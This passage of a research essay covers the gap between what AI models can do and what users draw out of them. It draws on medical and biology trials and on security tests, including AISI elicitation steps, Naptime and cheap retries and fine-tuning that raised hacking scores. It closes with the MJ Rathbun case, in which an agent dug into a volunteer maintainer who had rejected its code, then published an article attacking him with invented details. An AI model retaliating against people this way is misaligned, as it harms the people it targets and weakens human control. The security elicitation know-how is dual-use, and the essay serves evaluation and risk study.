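A deployer who tests a model learns only what it does in her hands. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how much that can leave out. They gave people tasks in medicine or biology, let some of them use AI models and restricted the others to search engines or other ordinary sources. Some teams also gave the same tasks to the models with no user involved. Two subtractions then give two different quantities:

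uplift = score of people with the model − score of people without it

elicitation gap ≈ score of the model alone − score of people with the model

The second is only an estimate, because it uses the model's performance alone as a stand-in for what skilled users could get out of it. The two quantities can differ widely. In these trials, participants sometimes gained nothing from a model that would have solved the task by itself, and sometimes gained a lot but still did much worse than the model alone.

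*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Medical scenarios

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in Nature Medicine, reports the largest trial, in which Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to act out medical scenarios and work out what was wrong. Tested alone, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

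Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that people without access to the models did about as well as those with access. So the uplift was roughly zero, while the elicitation gap was at least 60 percentage points.

A user who comes away from such a conversation with a wrong answer can make either of the two errors that matter for deployers. She may decide that the model is no good at medicine if she finds out that her answer was wrong, or trust the model too much if she doesn't.

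Sayres and colleagues, who work at Google, attribute the gap to users' difficulty giving the models enough context. Someone with a swollen calf, for example, may not think to mention a long flight the week before. A doctor would ask about recent travel, because doctors learn to take a patient's history.

Part of the problem lies with the models. Sayres and colleagues cite evidence that models do much worse when details arrive over several messages than when they arrive all at once. They also built a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks for missing details, and had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both it and the ordinary version, in random order. People rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. These ratings don't show that its advice was more accurate. But if a model that asks good questions does get more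 information from the same users, a small change in a product could suddenly reveal abilities its owner had never seen.

How users describe a problem can also change the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which some scenarios mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the recommendations, mostly toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (with a wide margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6).

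### Is the model's own score too high?

The 94.9% figure may overstate what the models can do. When researchers test a model alone, they usually give it a written case with the relevant facts already picked out. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that whoever wrote the prompt has already done the mental work of triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). A model that needs a clinician to write its prompts is less capable than one that can interview a patient itself.

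The same paper found that changing only the required answer format could move a model's score on a single case from 0% to 100%, and that much of the models' apparent weakness in ordinary conversation arose when graders converted free-text answers to a fixed scale. Some of the 60 points could therefore come from how researchers measured the two scores. It's unlikely that all of them do, especially since this criticism is about judging urgency and the 60 points are about naming a condition.

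People with some medical knowledge seem to get much more from a model than non-experts do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. The students' top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

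Students may know which details matter and recognize a good answer. The two trials used different cases and somewhat different tasks, so comparing them can't establish how much of the students' success was due to their training. Still, the contrast suggests that a florist and a doctor could use the same model and form very different opinions of its medical ability, both based on what they had seen.

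### Biology on paper

Even complete beginners did much better on written biology questions when they could use models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

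Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That number is an odds ratio, however, and not a ratio of accuracies:

odds = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. This is close to the study's adjusted figures, in which accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with the models, but still got more than four in five questions wrong.

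Strict marking partly explains such low scores. Several of the tests listed between four and ten statements per question and gave credit only to people who picked all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements would get it right one time in 16, or about 6%. On one of these tests, about viruses, novices scored 5.1% without models, which is close to chance, and 27.7% with them.

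That was also better than the 22.2% that experts scored on the same test using the internet. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than an expert.

Models working alone often did better still:

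| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Estimated elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18.3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | −0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% for the best model | −6.7 points |

On the first of these tests, the novices would have roughly doubled their score by copying out the models' answers.

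The last row shows the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more when a task is open-ended, which may be true. A few participants also found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using it early for that reason. The same happened with LAB-Bench, though with fewer questions. Any answers people found this way would raise their scores and make the elicitation gap look smaller than it was.

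Models provided no uplift on a long virology task, in which people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper but had not given it to the models, which they suspect is why the models' advantage disappeared. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

### Why the novices fell short of the models

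Zhang and colleagues think the novices may have relied on the models too little. Most (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Most people would advise beginners to check a model's answers, but doing so may have lowered their scores here, because they didn't know enough biology to tell a good answer from a bad one. This doesn't mean people should defer to models in general. These questions had fixed answers and a wrong one did no harm, whereas an agent's mistake could delete a customer's records.

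The novices were overconfident in their own answers, so they could doubt a model's correct answer while being certain of a wrong one they had reached themselves. When participants with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

They may also have misjudged how the models helped them. When asked what kind of help was most useful, 35% named explanations of concepts, 25% finding information, and only 12% spotting errors. But the share of written responses in which someone corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher among people with models. The two groups showed no clear difference in how often people explained things or did research independently. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers used AI models to label the responses and the true difference in error correction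 could be anywhere from 6 to 67 points.

Having models also made people more frustrated, according to the same labels. A deployer who judges an AI system by how pleasant it was to work with could easily underrate one that had tripled her score.

This study was small. Some of the participants had experience in testing language models and writing prompts, which few shop owners have, so the elicitation gap for a typical small deployer could well be larger.

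### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written tests don't measure physical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

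The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modeled the skills needed to produce a virus, without using a dangerous one. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). If one more person in the model group had succeeded, the rates would have been almost equal.

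With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because the tasks proved harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

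Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with access to models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the data, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to 2.62.

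They also asked participants how helpful they thought the models were. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models came to believe the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Participants couldn't see how they would have done in the other group. A participant with models knew that her cells had died again but not how many more attempts she would have needed without the models, and a participant without them knew only that the internet wasn't enough. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so perhaps each blamed its own tools for how hard the task was. Hong and colleagues conclude from the same similarity that the models themselves must have disappointed people, which also fits the data. They argue that if the task's difficulty had been the cause, belief in the models would not have fallen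 in one group and risen in the other.

### Unskilled users or limited models

The fall in belief may have been a mistake, because the models may have been able to give correct answers that participants failed to draw out. Some benchmark scores were high at the time; o3, for example, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But in the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

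Or perhaps the participants had correctly learned from experience that the models of mid-2025 were not much help at a laboratory bench. The models often gave wrong answers in the hardest planning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Even professional scientists seem to get less from AI in this kind of work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

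Heavier use of the models did not predict success, but this is weak evidence that the models lacked the answers. Hong and colleagues could check the relationship only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Even there, the estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 2.73, a range that includes both a large benefit and moderate harm. People also choose how much to use a model, and those who are struggling probably ask more questions. Asking many vague questions doesn't necessarily draw more out of a model than asking a few good ones.

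Better evidence came in November 2026 from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. The paper described a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysis looked at a planning step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method for one of the core tasks. A model should be able to help with that as easily as with a written test.

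Rodriguez and colleagues found that fewer people with models had planned the task correctly than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most people appeared to have planned correctly and then failed to carry out the plan. But many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, some right and some wrong. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 had chosen the right materials, and only 29 of those had also used the right method.

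| Measure | Original analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who had planned correctly | 56 | 29 |
| People who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Share of good plans that succeeded | 21% | 41% |

So 27 of the 44 people who had seemed to fail for lack of practical skill had gone wrong at the planning stage. Some would no doubt have failed later anyway. The counts also cover only the people who had models, so they don't show whether the models made planning better or worse than searching the internet did.

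The new analysis supports parts of both explanations. Models frequently gave incorrect advice, so participants had good reason to be disappointed. The models also did much worse with poorly written prompts, so more skillful users would have got more out of them. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. A participant who left in August 2025 convinced that AI couldn't do this kind of planning may have been right at the time, but that belief could have been badly wrong a year later.

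The participants rated how much the models had helped them. If the true uplift was small, a low rating was accurate, and someone would underestimate the models only by inferring from it that they can't do much.

### A larger trial of written plans

Another recent trial distinguishes what a model outputs from what its users can do with it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a model not yet released would help non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 527 participants wrote plans for imaginary scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

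Some participants had the model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised it with the model's help. The team counted an uplift as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held whether people started with the model or added it later.

Across the four fields, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% (biology) to 69% (chemistry) of cases. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological field. Even in chemistry, people's plans didn't improve enough to count as a material uplift. After Gupta and colleagues changed the model, it no longer crossed their thresholds in the radiological field either.

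The participants may have been unable to turn good instruction into a better plan. Or the other group may already have found much of the same information on the internet, so that even a very capable model would add little. The trial didn't score the model working alone, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The expert ratings indicate that the model wasn't weak at chemistry, though someone who looked only at the uplift in that subject might conclude that it was.

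How people used the model also affected their scores. In at least one field, starting with the model and adding it later had opposite effects, with one significantly raising scores and the other significantly lowering them. This difference was unrelated to the model's knowledge.

### How specialists read the laboratory result

Even some specialists became less worried about AI after seeing what novices had done with it. A group of subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. The result surprised most of them, and METR reports that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed noticeably after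 the forecasters saw the result and each other's predictions.

That was a reasonable response to a trial of whether novices could do the work with the models of the time. METR's post warns against drawing broader conclusions from the trial, because trials like this measure a model's capability and its users' skill together. Users may be slow to learn how to get the best from a model, and other companies can take months to build tools that make it more useful. The post concludes that policymakers shouldn't rely on such trials alone.

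If specialists need that warning, so does a bakery owner who has tried a chatbot for two weeks. She is running the same kind of trial, but with one participant, no comparison group and no measure of how the model would have done by itself.

### Disappointment without any help from columnists

The main lesson for a deployer is that a disappointing experience can hide a model's capability even if she has never read any AI skepticism. The laboratory trial supports this especially well because it was randomized. It ran in the summer of 2025, just after the headlines about Apple's puzzle study, and some participants probably saw them. But chance decided who got models, so both groups should have read and heard much the same things outside the laboratory. One group's belief in the models fell while the other's rose, and whether participants had models to use explains this much better than coverage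 of AI does.

This also fits the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people who had worked with an unreliable invented model rated language models lower than people who had not yet used it. But direct experience doesn't always lower people's opinions, and the students who diagnosed rheumatology cases with a model had good reason to be impressed.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot why her client's accounts don't balance, but forgets to mention that the client also has an account in euros. The chatbot sends her looking for a typing error that isn't there, and after three evenings she decides that AI is no good at accounts. In the terms used earlier, she has a large elicitation gap but no belief gap, because her opinion of AI matches the results she saw.

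A month later, her accounting software adds an agent that can open every account by itself. The model may be no better than before, but it no longer depends on her to tell it about the euros. In the medical trial, too, people got poor results largely because they left out information the models needed. An agent that can read files and search a mailbox can find some of that information on its own, so a person's experience with a chatbot may be an especially poor guide to what an agent will do. None of these trials tested agents, so it is uncertain how much difference this makes.

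The trials also didn't measure precautions. People who find a model disappointing may stop using it or check its work more closely. The risk arises if the bookkeeper leaves the agent on because it came with the software but, remembering those three disappointing evenings, doesn't think about its permissions.

Public skepticism could make a deployer underestimate a model even more if it led her to give up after one bad answer instead of rewriting her question, but these trials didn't compare people who had heard different things about AI.

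The bookkeeper could check her conclusion fairly easily. In the medical trial, the models went from failing most of the time to succeeding almost always when they got the whole scenario at once. She could take a problem she has already solved, write down every relevant fact, including the ones she would normally leave out, and give it to a current model several times. If the model solves the problem, she has learned that her earlier results depended on her questions as much as on the model. If it fails, she has learned less, because a more skilled user might still get the answer from it.

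The result also has a short life. During the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, AI companies released four new leading models.

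## Security tests: what skilled testers get from the same model

A deployer would have to do much more than reword her question and ask again to find out what a model can do at its best. Professional testers make that extra effort, and their most careful measurements of what it adds come from software security, where success is easy to check because a program either crashes or keeps running. The results matter to deployers because an agent that is good at getting past security controls could get past its owner's.

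### How testers draw out a capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains how its staff try to improve a model's performance after the developer has finished training it. It covers most of the steps below, and other security researchers add larger budgets and further training. Suppose the task is to find a flaw in a small program.

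1. The testers write clear instructions, which state what counts as success and encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts.
2. They give it tools, such as a command line, so that it can run the program instead of guessing what the program would do.
3. They put it in a loop, in which software passes the result of each action back to the model so that it can correct its mistakes. Testers call this software a scaffold.
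4. They let it try several times and keep the best answer, or have copies of the model criticize one another's work.
5. They allow it more computing, usually counted in tokens, before they stop a run.
6. They train it further, for example on records of its own successes.

AISI cites research in which such methods improved a model's performance about as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. It also points out that attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing power, so they will not all get the same performance from the same model.

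### How Naptime raised the scores

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tested, among other things, whether models could find and exploit flaws in small programs. The results were poor, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's entire source code and had to give a single answer without writing out its reasoning. They built a system called Naptime that let models reason at length, look up parts of the code, run their own scripts and watch the program as it ran. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system checked the result automatically.

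The table shows average scores on the benchmark's "Buffer Overflow" tests, where 1.00 means the model fully solved every one.

| Model | Original setup, 1 attempt | Original setup, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
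| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Glazunov and Brand describe the improvement as up to twentyfold, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. That figure combines the effects of better tools and more attempts. For GPT-4 Turbo, the new setup accounted for most of the improvement. It raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 on a single attempt, while 20 attempts in the original setup reached only 0.20.

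The weaker models gained much less, partly because the prompt never told them to look for a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling them to, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A user who didn't add that sentence would have judged the same model and tools to be much less capable.

On the harder "Advanced Memory Corruption" tests, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime and 20 attempts. Not all of that rise came from better elicitation. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the programs also had an unintended easy solution, and the 0.76 fell to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed it.

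They still thought models had to improve substantially before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's practical conclusion may therefore have been right for 2024, but its scores were poor evidence for it.

### Retries and further training for under $36

Attackers without Google's expertise can also make this kind of improvement. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download, improve itself without outside help. They tested it on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a "capture the flag" contest for high school students. In such contests, players prove they have solved a security problem by finding a hidden piece of text.

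With a simple setup of one attempt and up to 20 rounds of action, the model solved 58% of the tasks. Spending less than $36 on computing raised this to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best. The higher score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so part of the gain comes from having more attempts.

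Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 records of its own successful attempts, and this made it better at tasks it had not seen. Training it for longer made its attempts more alike, though, which reduced the benefit of trying again.

### Larger computing budgets

Until recently, giving a model more time on a security task rarely helped, because the model would lose track of the task or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models with much larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

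Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure the success rates precisely.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains why a low token limit can hide so much of a model's ability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts them off first, and the model appears unable to do them. AISI estimates the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of security tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability from about two hours to about 14 hours.

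AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's main set of security tests on every attempt, even with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Anyone who had tested it only on that task with the limit could have concluded that it could not solve the task.

AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual computing budget. These results fit Karpathy's suggestion that people who use AI for advice see little of what it can do in technical work.

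### A few trials, then thousands of runs

Most deployers try a system a few times and then leave it running. Two calculations show why a short trial can mislead them.

Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance on each attempt of getting into a folder that its owner meant to keep closed, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting in at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

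If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, an owner who tries it three times has about an 86% chance (0.95^3) of seeing it fail every time. She would probably conclude that the model can't do the task.

The second calculation starts from what she has seen. If the agent fails in all ten of ten trials, how high could its success rate still be? The usual approach is to find the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

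(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

At 95% confidence, ten failures without a success rule out a success rate above about 26%. The true rate could be much lower, but these results don't exclude 20% or 5%. With more trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures and no successes.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. The table assumes an agent has a fixed chance of making a harmful mistake each time it runs.

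| Chance per run | Chance that ten trials show nothing wrong | Chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | practically certain |
| 1% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 10% |

If the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each email, an owner who watches it handle ten will probably see nothing wrong. If she then lets it handle 1,000 by itself, she should expect about ten mistakes.

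Something similar can happen to professional testers. AISI runs a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a team that made only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success.

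But real attempts are seldom fully independent, so 92% can be far too high. If the agent can never get into half of the folders and has a 10% chance per attempt with the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but after 50 attempts it will have got into only about half of all the folders. Repetition also added almost nothing in the original CyberSecEval 2 setup, which was poor: Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose only from 0.01 with one attempt to 0.02 with 20.

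A failed attempt can also make the next one less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that an attacker can restart, such as studying a copy of a program, from tasks where failed attempts change the target, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Retries help much less with the second kind.

### Beliefs that go out of date

Even a long and careful trial measures only the model that the deployer had at the time. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot lets anyone download K3's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and at K3.1 Pro's launch it planned to publish that model's weights by November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's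 in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

Moonshot had tried to hold that figure down and limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. A version trained on the uncut data scored 90.5%, so the cuts removed less than ten points of a gain of 57. Much of the rest probably came from general improvements in the model's programming, which Moonshot wanted.

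The released model's score may not be its limit either. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that someone who downloads a model can make it better at hacking with a little further training, and Moonshot can't recall the weights once people have them.

Someone who tested K3 thoroughly in August and assumed its successor performed the same would have been wrong by 48 percentage points before the end of October, even if she had read nothing dismissive about AI. If she used the model through another company's product, she might not notice when that company switched versions. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

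In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then considerably exceeded that trend.

### Laboratory scores and ordinary use

A skilled tester's score can greatly overstate what an ordinary deployer's agent will do. Testers tell the model to attack something, which an ordinary deployer, such as a florist, would never do. "The Last Ones" has a deliberate route through the network, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3, which are on in the public versions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems in realistic simulated networks and found that they completed some of the attacks, but results varied a lot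 from run to run and the systems struggled with long sequences of steps.

Much of this objection is right. A model's skill at attacking a network on request doesn't show how often it would do anything similar unasked. An owner who expects her agent to stick to invoices will usually be right.

The objection is weaker for the expert setup. Glazunov and Brand had to build tools and a loop for their models in 2024, but agents now come with both. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run a command, read the error message and try something else without special setup by the user.

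METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete without help, compared such products with its own scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a very simple loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a more elaborate loop that generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code outperformed the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed the more elaborate loop in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

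So the agent a hobbyist installs can do about as well on software tasks as a specialist's setup. But METR's scaffolds don't represent the most anyone could get out of these models, and METR gave each model at least eight million tokens per task.

The choice of agent program seems to affect cost more than success. In Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, two models each worked on 50 programming tasks in three free agent programs. For a given model, success rates differed between programs by no more than eight percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A fixed monthly budget could therefore stop an agent in one program from finishing a task that it would have finished in another.

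### People and agents with the same models

A university hacking contest provides the best comparison between people using a model and the same model working as an agent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied the 24-hour contest, which had 17 new challenges. The researchers gave 41 contestants an assistant that offered three Claude models. They also tested autonomous agents running the same models, with up to three attempts at each challenge.

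Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 points, which would have placed it third among the human teams. A security company's agent using the same model scored 4,900, enough for second place, and its computing cost less than $100.

Contestants with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little or none. Some of that difference may reflect knowledge of security rather than skill with AI. But Tang and colleagues found that inexperienced users wrote vague requests and left out details the model needed, much like the participants in the medical trials. Some low-scoring teams kept resubmitting a whole challenge in the same conversation. That worked only 13% of the time, perhaps because the earlier failures were still in the conversation and the model continued with the same wrong approach.

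After the contest, the participants expected less of AI and trusted its answers less than before. They complained of bad reasoning, invented details and refusals to help. But 91% of the refusals occurred in novices' conversations, and the autonomous agents didn't run into the same problems, so the participants' disappointment was a poor guide to what the models could do.

Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand the AI's commands before running them. During it, they typically ran a suggested command and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people become careful when they trust AI less, or that they are careless only when they think it is weak. Haste is less risky in a contest than in an office, but people who run small businesses face similar time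 pressure.

Two studies from RAND suggest how quickly agents have changed what beginners can get from AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 157 people, half of whom could use chatbots based on leading 2025 models. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

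For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. A person only had to step in occasionally when a process got stuck.

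RAND changed two things at once by using newer models and running them as agents. Researchers, not novices, ran Claude Code, and one model built on progress an earlier one had left on the target system. The contest is stronger evidence that the agent itself makes a difference, because the people and agents in it used the same models.

In security and programming, agents seem to have closed much of the elicitation gap that came from users lacking tools and not knowing how to prompt. The remaining gap depends more on how much computing the user pays for and how many attempts she allows. A beginner who gives an agent a hard technical problem will see far more of its capability than she would have seen from a chatbot in 2025, though one who only asks for captions will still see almost none of it.

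## MJ Rathbun: an amateur's agent attacks a volunteer programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later explained anonymously how they had set it up and what they thought could go wrong. Their account can help show whether they had thought AI was too weak to do harm.

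### OpenClaw

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the software connects an existing AI model to a computer so that the model can run commands and change files. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes three parts: written instructions about how the agent should behave, connections to services such as email, and a timer that lets it act on its own schedule. Because of the timer, an OpenClaw agent can check for new messages and answer them while its owner sleeps.

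The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of the software as a weekend project in November 2025. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that it took its present name on January 29, 2026, and was soon gaining more than 17,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) a day on GitHub, where programmers share code. UNU's *the lobster in the machine* repeats two stories that spread about it. In one, an agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car overnight. In the other, an agent sent a legal rebuttal to an insurer without instructions from its owner.

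### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) recounts that matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to review a flood of poor AI-written code. They had required every submission to involve a human who understands it.

MJ Rathbun offered a change that it said would speed up one operation by 36%. According to Willison (2026), the project had labeled the task a "Good first issue". Programmers use that label for easy jobs that help newcomers learn. Shambaugh closed the request and said the task was meant for human contributors.

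The agent described what it did next in its own post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It wrote what it called a "scathing blog post", published it on its website and linked to it under the closed request. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. Its list of lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

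The article, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and afraid AI would replace him. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent searched, wrote and published with the same tools it used for its normal work, and did not need to break into anything. It later posted an apology, then kept offering code to other projects.

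### What 59 hours of activity can prove

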